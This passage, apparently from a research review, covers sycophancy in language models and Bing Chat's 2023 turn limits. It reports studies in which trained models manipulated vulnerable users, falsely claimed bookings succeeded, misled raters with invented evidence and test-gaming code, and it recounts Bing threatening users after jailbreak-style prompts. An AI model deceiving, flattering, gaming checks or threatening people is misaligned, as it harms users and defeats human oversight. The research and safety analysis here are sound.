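| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Across all nine, the score rose by only about 0.3 points on average. If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy in these models, the scores should have risen much more at that stage.

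The 92% figure slightly overstates the case, because a model that sided with users as often as it opposed them would score 50% on the Perez test, not zero. If only agreement above 50% is counted, Tülu 3 had about 83% of its later excess before preference training, while OLMo 3 had only about 68% of its final excess after supervised fine-tuning. Most of OLMo 3's remaining excess came after preference training, in a last stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which added 11.7 points for reasons nobody has explained.

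Supervised fine-tuning also had mixed effects on sycophancy. It raised the ELEPHANT scores by 27 to 35 points, but all three models gave up correct answers less often after it than their base versions did. In SmolLM3, an extra stage between pre-training and supervised fine-tuning had already raised agreement with users' opinions to 96%, and supervised fine-tuning then reduced it slightly. Sycophancy seems to be several behaviours, and training can increase some while reducing others.

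Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They recorded a model's internal activity when its answer agreed with the user and when it disagreed, then averaged the difference over 450 questions to get a direction in the model's internal space. They scored training examples by how far the model's activity pointed in that direction when it read them. Supervised fine-tuning examples scored about as high on average as preference examples, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family all came from supervised fine-tuning.

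This evidence is weaker than the test scores. The top dataset for OLMo 3 consists of mathematical word problems about invented people, such as a beef farmer called Mr. Johnson who weighs his cattle. Solving these seems unlikely to teach a model to flatter. The measure may partly detect cheerful wording and named characters, which Yang and colleagues noticed in the high-scoring datasets. Counting examples is also a poor way to judge their influence, since preference training explicitly pushes a model towards one reply and away from another. In all three families the preferred replies scored slightly higher than the rejected ones, so by this measure the preference data favoured sycophancy.

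### Whose preferences the open models learned

The preference data for these models came mostly or entirely from AI systems. In the Tülu 3 recipe, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored replies for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. SmolLM3 reused Tülu 3's comparisons and added pairs in which a reply from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model counted as better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. OLMo 3 combined similar pairs of replies from a strong and a weak model with pairs that an AI judge had compared. An AI judge told to value truthfulness has no feelings that a chatbot could flatter, and a large model's reply is likely to beat a tiny model's because it is more competent.

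The results therefore don't show what thumbs-up data does, since the people who click are often judging replies about their own plans and beliefs. Yang and colleagues did score one set of human choices, in which Reddit users had voted on replies to other people's posts. The winning reply pointed further in the sycophantic direction in about 52% of pairs. But people may well like flattery less when it is meant for someone else.

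Human ratings may also have influenced these models indirectly. Much of the supervised fine-tuning data came from leading commercial models, which their developers had already trained on preferences. If GPT-4o learned an agreeable manner from its users, a smaller model could pick it up by copying GPT-4o's answers, and in the tests it would look like an effect of supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Their result is good evidence that fixing only the preference stage will leave most of the problem in place, but much weaker evidence that human preferences don't contribute to it.

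### How strongly human comparisons favour agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined human preferences directly. They start from the premise that agreement is often correct, whereas ELEPHANT can count emotional validation against a model even when it is deserved. They used an AI grader that first judges whether the user's claim is valid and then rates the reply on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched human majority labels on 92% of 299 examples.

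They applied it to three datasets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users on an open website. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, collected to study differences in values.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
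|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak and note that it is often largest when the user is right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, the dataset closest to live user feedback, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The size of the gap evidently depends heavily on who the raters are and what they think they are being asked.

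A weak preference in the data can also become a strong one in the chatbot. Excluding ties, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If a model starts out writing the agreeable and the less agreeable reply equally often, the ideal trained model would write the agreeable one 86% of the time with the penalty weight β at 0.2, and 97% of the time with β at 0.1. These figures illustrate the upper end of the effect, because the more agreeable replies may have won partly for other reasons, which a good reward model would also learn. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the human data, so the actual effect is unknown.

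They trained models with AI judges and found that replacing human raters doesn't necessarily remove sycophancy. They searched for values that might make a judge favour sycophancy and picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote a scoring rubric for each, following instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

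The researchers then trained a small Llama model against each rubric, and against an opposite rubric that played the value down. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to play it down. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown steadily during training. It was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. With 20 randomly chosen values, training a model to show the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. So a badly worded rubric can teach sycophancy, but a rubric about being nice to people won't always do so. The average effect of 3 points is also modest, given that the researchers deliberately searched for bad cases.

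### Sycophancy without any ratings

An experiment at the Oxford Internet Institute showed that supervised fine-tuning alone can make a model more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations with chatbots and had each reply rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, without using ratings or a reward model, and then asked the models factual and medical questions.

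The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The difference rose to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, even without a stated false belief. Most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a developer could easily miss the increase in errors.

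Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models were about as accurate as the originals or better, so fine-tuning itself probably did not cause the errors. The most likely explanation is that warm language in human writing tends to come with a reluctance to contradict people, and the models learned both together. Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone alone did not make a given reply more persuasive. Training for a friendly tone is dangerous because it can also change what the replies say.

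Instructing a model to be warm can produce some of this effect without fine-tuning. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) put such instructions in the system prompt of two models. Errors rose by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs, though less consistently than after fine-tuning.

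Giving a model information about the user can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with messages written to elicit undeserved agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average when a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, which suggests that developers can do a lot to limit the effect.

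The profile's effect is also a problem for conversation limits. A long technical conversation between the profile and the message roughly halved the effect, to 3.9 points. If a product inserts a stored profile at the start of each session, every restart forced by a turn limit would put the profile right before the user's next message, where it increased sycophancy most. Clearing the conversation therefore doesn't remove this cause of sycophancy. However, the experiment used synthetic users and single replies, and real memory features may insert less information, or information that is less relevant.

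### When approval is the only goal

The experiments so far measure average tendencies, but a more serious worry about live feedback is that a chatbot could learn to treat some users much worse than others. People want different things from chatbots. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) examined about 3,600 Reddit posts and their comments. They found that praise irritated many users, while others, especially people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, sought affirmation. If both groups rate the replies they get, a model could get higher ratings by telling them apart.

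*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of ratings on chatbots, using simulated users. The researchers trained small open models by reinforcement learning to earn positive feedback in four settings: therapy-style conversations, travel booking, advice about risky actions and political questions. The training algorithm learned from single replies marked good or bad, much like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The models reliably learned to game the feedback. Some told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and some encouraged a user with a history of addiction to take drugs again.

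The researchers then varied how many users would reward such behaviour. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. This happens because the ideal solution in training weighs the possible replies separately for each prompt, so a chatbot doesn't need one policy for all its users. Suppose a manipulative reply gets a reward of +1 from susceptible users and −1 from the rest. A chatbot that used it on everyone would average −0.96, and training would eliminate the behaviour, but a chatbot that used it only on the 2% would get +1 every time.

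This makes the failure hard to find. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two susceptible users, and the overall satisfaction score would look excellent because those two are satisfied too. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to reveal what the models had learned. A chatbot can therefore serve a vulnerable minority badly while doing well on every average that Yang and colleagues measured.

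Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, mixing ordinary safety training into each round and using another language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, and the models sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the judge did not detect. A separate safety reward like Meta's may work better than filtering, because it penalises bad replies instead of only removing them from the training data, but it still depends on a judge that can detect manipulation.

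The simulation has limits. Language models played the users, and the researchers decided in advance which users would reward harmful replies. Approval was also the main or only goal, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined it with other reward signals. The 2% result establishes that a model can learn to target a small group under these conditions, but not that any commercial chatbot has done so. In tests like these, researchers also often define sycophancy without asking users what they perceive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found this gap throughout the measurement studies they reviewed in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*.

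### When the raters can't spot the mistake

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether careful, paid raters with no personal stake in the reply can accurately judge answers from the models they train. The researchers gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The answers were either responses to questions about long passages of text or solutions to programming problems. Participants judged answers from the same models before and after RLHF, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known correct ones.

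After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple checks an evaluator was likely to run but failed on other cases.

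Nobody intended to train deceptive models. If a rater can't distinguish a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, both earn the same reward, and persuasion may be easier to learn. This failure differs from flattery because the rater wants the truth but still rewards the wrong answer, so telling raters to value accuracy would not fix it.

The models were small and the time limits tight, so the effect may be a different size in current systems. Developers now use automatic checks for mathematics and programming, which a persuasive explanation can't influence, but these checks don't work for most personal advice. More time, better tools or help from another model might let raters catch more errors, although the second model could miss the same kinds of errors that the first one makes.

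Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Probes of this kind had worked on models deliberately trained to deceive, but this one did not reliably detect the errors that ordinary RLHF had made more convincing.

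## Bing Chat's limit of five turns

Training on ratings can correct only the mistakes that raters notice, whereas a company can limit the length of conversations before it understands what is wrong with its chatbot. Microsoft did this in February 2023, ten days after announcing a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. The chatbot had insulted and threatened several users and told a journalist that it loved him. Microsoft responded by stopping every conversation after five turns. Some users had published their conversations, so we can check what the limit would have prevented.

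### The first week

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February, according to Willison (2024) in *Notes from Bing Chat*. The chatbot answered questions using an OpenAI model and the results of its own web searches. Only people admitted from a waiting list could use it, and at first their conversations had no length limit.

Matt O'Brien, a reporter at the Associated Press (AP), asked Bing Chat about news coverage of its mistakes. The long conversation that followed grew steadily more hostile, according to NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, an AP report. The chatbot compared O'Brien to Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot, and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. It told a journalist at The Verge, without any evidence, that it had spied on Microsoft's staff through their webcams. According to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening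 Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023), the chatbot threatened to blackmail, hack and ruin Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, and then deleted the message.

The best-known conversation took place on the night of 14 February, when Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked with the chatbot for two hours. It said its name was Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, and insisted that Roose loved it and not his wife.

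In GBH's NPR report *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said these were a handful of cases among a million tester previews. He also said the company had not expected people to talk to a search engine for hours about personal matters.

### Microsoft's explanation and the limit

Microsoft explained the problem on Wednesday 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or reply in a tone its designers had not intended. It attributed this to the model getting confused in very long sessions about which question it was answering, and to the model sometimes mirroring the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft said that the unintended tone took a lot of prompting to produce and that most people would never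 see it.

Both reasons fit the way language models work. A long session leaves many earlier questions in the context that the model may return to, and in human writing one angry message often follows another. But a turn limit is better suited to preventing confusion than mirroring, because confusion should grow with the number of questions, while mirroring can begin with the first rude message. The limit only keeps mirroring from going on for long.

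On Friday 17 February, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, Bing stopped replying until the user clicked a broom icon, which cleared the context and started a new conversation.

Microsoft based the limit on data showing that the vast majority of people found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It had also told Fortune that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, as Prakash (2023) reported in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*. So the limit would inconvenience few people who had come to search. However, if Microsoft was counting only users' messages, about one conversation in ten reached 15 turns, the length at which it had seen trouble. If it was also counting Bing's replies, 15 messages was only seven or eight turns.

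A five-turn limit is much stricter than Microsoft's explanation required. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90,000 conversations last 5 turns and 10,000 last 20. Each reply up to turn 14 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being hostile, and each later reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Without a limit, there would be about 66 hostile replies, 60 of them in the last six turns of the long conversations. If Bing cleared the context every five turns and people continued in new sessions, all 650,000 replies would have the lower risk, and about six or seven would be hostile.

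If the risk rose only from turn 15, a limit of 14 turns would work as well as a limit of five. The stricter limit makes sense only if the risk rises well before then, or if Microsoft didn't know when it rose. Microsoft did not publish the share of bad replies at each turn, though researchers have since measured it for other models.

### Which conversations five turns would have stopped

The published conversations suggest that the trouble often began early. The programmer Simon Willison collected several of them in a blog post, *Bing* (Willison, 2023). Others come from news reports and from the technology analyst Ben Thompson's newsletter, Stratechery (2023). The table counts from the first message shown, so if the user left out the beginning, the failure came later than the table indicates.

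| Conversation | What Bing did | Turn | Would a five-turn limit have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin von Hagen, first | Called the user a threat and put its rules above not harming the user | 1 | No |
| Marvin von Hagen, second | Warned of legal consequences, then threatened to expose personal information | 2 and 3 | No |
| Lost memory | Claimed to remember an earlier session, then pleaded for help | 1 and 3 | No |
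| *Avatar* showtimes | Gave a false answer | 2 | No |
| *Avatar* showtimes | Insulted the user | 8 or later | Yes |
| Ben Thompson | Described ways of taking revenge on von Hagen | 6 | Yes, by one turn |
| Associated Press | Became defensive | After "just a handful of questions" | Unclear |
| Associated Press | Compared the reporter to Hitler | Late in a long conversation | Almost certainly |
| Kevin Roose | Described its destructive wishes | Unknown | Unclear |
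| Kevin Roose | Declared its love | About the last third of two hours | Almost certainly |

Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, tricked Bing into printing its hidden instructions and posted them on Twitter. Five days later, he asked Bing what it knew about him and whether protecting its rules was more important than not harming him. Bing searched the web, found the tweets and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and safety". It said that its rules were more important, and that it would report him to the authorities if he hacked it again.

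All of this was in one reply, so no turn limit could have prevented it. Von Hagen's question invited a conflict but was not rude, and there was no long context to confuse the model. In the second conversation, which NDTV reported, von Hagen did provoke Bing, by claiming he could shut it down and then accusing it of bluffing. By its third reply, Bing was threatening to ruin his chances of getting a job or a degree.

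The *Avatar* conversation is better evidence for a limit. A Reddit user asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing, and Bing replied that the film, which had come out two months earlier, was not out yet. It then insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. No earlier than the eighth turn, it wrote, "You are wasting my time and yours." At least four turns later, it demanded an apology and threatened to end the conversation. A limit of five turns would have stopped the conversation before the abuse, though the user would still have received a wrong answer.

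The model was more likely continuing in its own tone than mirroring the user's, since the user stayed fairly polite throughout. After several denials, an even firmer denial was probably the most likely continuation.

The limit would have ended Ben Thompson's conversation with Bing just before its behaviour changed. Bing calmly answered five questions about von Hagen and said it had no desire to retaliate. In the sixth message, Thompson told it to pretend that its rules did not apply. Bing then wrote several paragraphs about how it might take revenge, which disappeared before Thompson could take a screenshot. A user with only five turns could have made the same request sooner, though it may not have worked without the earlier questions.

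O'Brien and Lazar also saw Bing erase a reply after displaying it. Microsoft evidently already had some kind of content check, but it ran too late. A check that ran before the text appeared could have caught these replies at any turn.

A limit would have changed Roose's conversation the most. In an interview published as *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (Thompson, 2023), Roose said he started with Bing's abilities and limitations and then moved on to its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of themselves that people hide. Bing responded with a monologue about destructive things it might do. Later it described wanting to steal nuclear secrets and release a deadly virus, and the declarations of love came after that. Five turns would not have left room for all this, but Roose reached the shadow self after only a few topics, and another user could have started with it.

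People share conversations because they are strange, so these examples can't show how common early failures were compared with late ones. But they do show that some failures happened in sessions of fewer than 15 questions. With the invented numbers above, a limit would still leave a few hostile replies in the early turns, and Bing had so many users that some would see them.

### What the broom could clear

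Clearing the history removed earlier messages that could keep influencing Bing even after a user changed the subject. Late in the conversation, Roose asked Bing for help buying a rake. It gave a detailed list of things to consider and then, GBH reported, went back to saying it wanted to love Roose and be loved. Its earlier declarations were still in the context. Ben Thompson similarly found that the Sydney persona depended on recent text. A web search often brought back the ordinary search assistant, and Thompson sometimes had to start again to recover Sydney.

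The turn limit ends a session, but users remember what worked. Thompson compared the experience to a video game in which players start over each time they die but keep some of their equipment. A Reddit user, mirobin, spent about an hour restarting sessions and rewording the opening message, using Bing's earlier reactions as a guide. mirobin wanted to discuss a sensitive topic without getting a hostile reply, but the same method works for someone trying to provoke one. The limits of 5 turns per session and 50 per day allowed ten full-length sessions a day, or many more short ones.

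Bing could also find material for a quarrel on the web, which clearing the conversation did not affect. When von Hagen asked Bing for its opinion, its search results contained the tweets about its rules. A new session would run the same search, and every news story about Sydney added more such text for Bing to find.

These early failures suggest that something was also wrong with the model or its instructions. Willison suspected that Microsoft had relied on written instructions instead of RLHF. The instructions von Hagen extracted told the chatbot to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" and not to be controversial or off-topic. Willison pointed out that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, had been public since November without producing anything like Bing's range of bizarre replies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the AP that it was "utterly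 bizarre" for Microsoft to have removed ChatGPT's guardrails.

The instructions are weak evidence, since a developer can use both RLHF and a system prompt. The comparison with ChatGPT is stronger evidence, but ChatGPT could not search the web at the time, so it would not have found von Hagen's tweets. Better training would still probably have helped in the first few turns, where the limit had no effect.

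### From five turns to thirty

Users objected to the limit almost at once. Five days after it took effect, Microsoft said in *The new Bing and Edge* that many wanted longer chats back so they could search more effectively. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* described the chatbot as useless under the limit for coding or formatting text, because such work usually needs several rounds of correction. Users who ran out of turns had to explain the task again because the model no longer had the earlier text. Ordinary Bing searches also counted towards the daily total at first.

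Some people missed the behaviour that Microsoft was trying to stop. Ben Thompson had found Sydney "positively gripping" and web searches irritating, and he wanted a company to sell an unrestricted version.

Microsoft began raising the limit within a week. The later figures in the table come from four 2023 articles: Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits*, Endicott's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, and Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* and *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*.

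| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| Five days later | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| Later in March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The limit briefly fell from eight turns back to six before Microsoft raised it to ten. Microsoft tried a limit of 20 over a weekend before making it permanent, a sensible precaution when nobody knows how many turns it takes for problems to begin. It later renamed the service Copilot, and it is unclear whether the service still has a fixed turn limit.

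Mehdi said on 8 March that Microsoft was confident enough to expand because the quality of the experience had steadily improved. The company had changed much more than the number of turns. Bing now declined many questions, replying that it preferred not to continue the conversation, and Roose found that it would no longer discuss its feelings or rules. Microsoft also let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies, and said it had fixed some behaviour that made Bing seem defensive or adversarial.

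Microsoft made all these changes within a few weeks and published no count of hostile replies before and after them, so no one can isolate the effect of the turn limit alone. But by mid-March it again allowed sessions of 15 questions, the length at which it had first reported trouble, so from then on it must have been relying mainly on its other changes. The five-turn limit is best understood as an emergency measure that gave Microsoft time to make them.

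Microsoft also gradually relaxed its policy of clearing chat history. In May, it announced that users would soon be able to return to old conversations, one of their most requested features. It was also exploring ways to carry context from a previous chat into a new one, which would make Bing more convenient but weaken the protection that a fresh start had provided.

### Why 71% approval was no warning

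In the same post that described the trouble with long sessions, Microsoft reported that 71% of users' ratings of the new AI-powered answers were thumbs-up. This figure may well have been a fair summary of Bing's performance as a search engine, but it is almost useless for detecting threats to users, because rare failures barely change an average.

Suppose that users rate a million replies, 100 of which are hostile. If all the hostile replies get a thumbs-down and 71% of the others get a thumbs-up, the overall approval rate is 70.99%. Removing every hostile reply would raise it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Improving 1% of the ordinary replies enough to turn a thumbs-down into a thumbs-up would raise it by about one point. A team that judged its work by the average would therefore have more reason to fix Bing's sports scores, which Microsoft listed among its weaknesses, than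 to stop its threats.

Even if hostile replies are rare, there can be many of them. Microsoft counted more than half a billion chats in Bing's first 90 days. If one chat in 100,000 had included a hostile reply, that would have been about 5,000 chats, or more than 50 a day.

A thumbs-down also doesn't show how bad a reply was, so a threat counts the same as an out-of-date football result. And some hostile replies may have received a thumbs-up. When Bing told Ben Thompson that it didn't think he was a good person, he called it "an incredible experience".

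The published conversations were much more informative than the ratings because they showed what users had asked, what Bing had replied and how each exchange had developed. Microsoft says it introduced the limit in response to a handful of such cases, and that its internal testing would not typically have produced sessions that long. Roose says the company's staff were clearly surprised when he contacted them before publishing his conversation with Sydney.

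## Experiments that measure safety as a conversation grows longer

Researchers have measured how the risk of a bad reply changes from turn to turn in models other than the one behind Bing Chat. They usually report the safe-response rate, which is the share of replies at a given turn that a judge labels safe.

### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

Most multi-turn safety tests stop after three to ten turns. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models in much longer conversations: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. A copy of the model being tested played a user who kept pursuing a fixed harmful request. The request was either for specialised medical advice that should come from a doctor, such as drug doses, or for dangerous information about building weapons. Llama Guard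 4, a separate safety classifier, labelled every reply.

In the shorter test, both sides wrote two alternative messages at each step, so the conversation branched like a tree. Each tree had 2,048 branches by the model's sixth reply, and the classifier judged all of them. The researchers used ten trees for each model and request. Because the number of branches doubles at every step, for long conversations they followed 2,500 single paths for each model and request, up to the 51st reply.

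| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply | Share of the decline by the 6th reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% | 67% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% | 75% |

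The last column shows that between 67% and 75% of the decline up to the 51st reply had happened by the sixth. These shares are approximate because the two tests sampled conversations differently, although Salmani and Lewis say the tests' results agree where they overlap.

These rates describe single replies, so they understate how many conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. If only 38% of sixth replies were safe, at least 62% of the conversations that reached a sixth reply contained an unsafe one.

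From about the 15th or 20th reply onwards, the model's replies kept getting worse even though the classifier labelled roughly half or more of the simulated user's messages safe, so the user was not simply becoming more aggressive. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and partial concessions still in the context make further concessions more likely. They are rightly cautious about this, because a message like "please continue" is harmless on its own but can still ask for something harmful.

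The experiment shows that a large decline can happen, but not how common it is. The models are small by 2026 standards, the experiment used only two requests, and few real users would ask for the same forbidden thing fifty times. No human checked the classifier's labels, and a hostile conversation may have influenced how the classifier labelled an ambiguous reply. Salmani and Lewis also don't claim that length alone caused the decline, since the number of turns, repeated requests and earlier model replies all increased together.

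Published multi-turn attacks make many models less safe, but the best commercial models may decline much less. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that leading commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.1 barely declined over three turns, while the median safety score across 22 models fell from 9.5 to 5.5 out of 10.

### What a five-turn cap would have prevented

Salmani and Lewis do not tabulate results for the fifth reply, the last that a five-turn cap would have allowed, but they say that safety began to fall at about the second. If it fell evenly over the first six replies, four-fifths of that fall would have happened before the cap took effect, and the safe-response rate at the fifth reply would have been between 47% and 69%.

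Limiting conversations to five turns would still have reduced the number of unsafe replies. If Llama's rate of unsafe replies to the medical request changed linearly between the measured points, one 50-turn conversation would contain about 31 unsafe replies, while ten separate five-turn conversations would contain about 11.

That helps if the harm comes from hearing bad advice repeatedly, but it helps much less against someone who needs a dangerous answer only once. On the same assumptions, each five-turn session has at least a 46% chance of containing an unsafe reply, so ten independent sessions would produce at least one more than 99% of the time. Only a one-turn limit would have kept these models at their opening level of safety, and it would have ruled out follow-up questions, which are a basic part of using a chatbot.

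### When starting again reduces the risk

The value of a cap depends on how the risk of failure changes during a conversation. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, describe this with the hazard, a measure from survival analysis. The hazard *h*(*t*) is the chance that a conversation fails for the first time at turn *t*, given that it has not failed before. The chance of getting through *n* turns without a failure is

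$$S(n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 - h(t)\big)$$

If every reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 50 turns is 39.5%, whether the turns take place in one session or ten. Under that assumption, a cap on conversation length reduces the risk only if it makes people stop chatting instead of starting a new session.

If the hazard instead depends on the conversation history, starting at 0.2% at turn 1 and rising by 0.2 percentage points with each turn, it reaches 1% at turn 5 and 10% at turn 50.

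| Pattern of risk | One session of 5 turns | One session of 50 turns | Ten sessions of 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Rising by 0.2 points a turn | 3.0% | 92.9% | 26.0% |

Clearing the context every five turns now cuts the risk from 93% to 26%, even if the user sends just as many messages.

Real conversations may follow neither pattern. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested how models respond to users who say they intend to treat themselves. Unsafe guidance appeared in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. Of 4,000 three-turn conversations, 71.6% contained at least one unsafe reply, and a five-turn cap would not have ended any of them early. The safety of first replies also did not reliably predict the safety of later ones. One model gave unsafe guidance at the first turn less often than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), but 96.2%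 of its initially safe conversations later became unsafe, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

Li and colleagues measured the hazard for nine models on 700 questions. They kept only the conversations in which the model's first answer was right, then tried to talk it out of that answer with up to eight follow-up messages. A sudden change in what the user was saying raised the hazard sharply, while a larger total amount of change over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard. The researchers think the models adapted. Another possible reason is that the conversations most likely to fail had already done so, and only the less vulnerable ones lasted long enough to accumulate more change.

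Li and colleagues also built a monitor that estimates the risk of a failure within the next two turns. On 140 new conversations, it warned of the failure in advance in 76% of those that failed and gave a false alarm in 19% of the rest. The median warning came two turns before the failure. A monitor like this could be much less disruptive than a cap. However, they ran it only on recorded conversations, so nobody knows whether stepping in at the warning would have prevented the failure.

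### Longer conversations without an attacker

Most people are not trying to make a chatbot fail, but long conversations can go wrong for them too. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) used tasks that models do well when they get the full instructions at once, such as writing code or solving word problems. It split the instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In a problem about a boy making snowballs, the user gives the number he makes in an hour in one message and how many melt in another.

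Performance fell by an average of 39% when instructions were split across several messages, in a test of 15 models over more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When the models got all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting up the instructions did not lose much information. The models tended to guess the missing details, give a full answer too early and then build on that answer even after the user supplied facts that contradicted it. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) repeated the experiment with five smaller open models, whose accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by about a third.

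This decline doesn't depend much on length. Laban and Hayashi split 31 of the tasks into two to eight pieces and tested two models. Performance dropped with only two pieces, and using more made little further difference, because the problem was that the models answered before the instructions were complete. Translating a document two sentences at a time caused no clear loss, since each new message left the earlier translations correct.

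Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the root cause is a misunderstanding between user and model, not a loss of ability. The original results partly support them. Performance in the best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could usually still do the task, but a wrong guess early on could make them fail.

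In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) tested length more directly by asking three small models 999 yes-or-no questions, either immediately or at the end of a conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns contained procedural chat, related facts, vague references to invented things, or attempts to push the model towards the wrong answer. As conversations got longer, accuracy improved in eight of the twelve combinations of model and conversation type, showed no clear change in three and declined in one.

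The exception was Qwen2.5-7B in misleading conversations. Its odds of giving a correct answer instead of a wrong one fell by roughly a quarter between the first turn and the 21st, and it became less likely to say that it didn't know. A user would therefore have got more wrong answers. But the same model became more accurate as procedural chat accumulated, so the content of the earlier turns evidently mattered more than their number.

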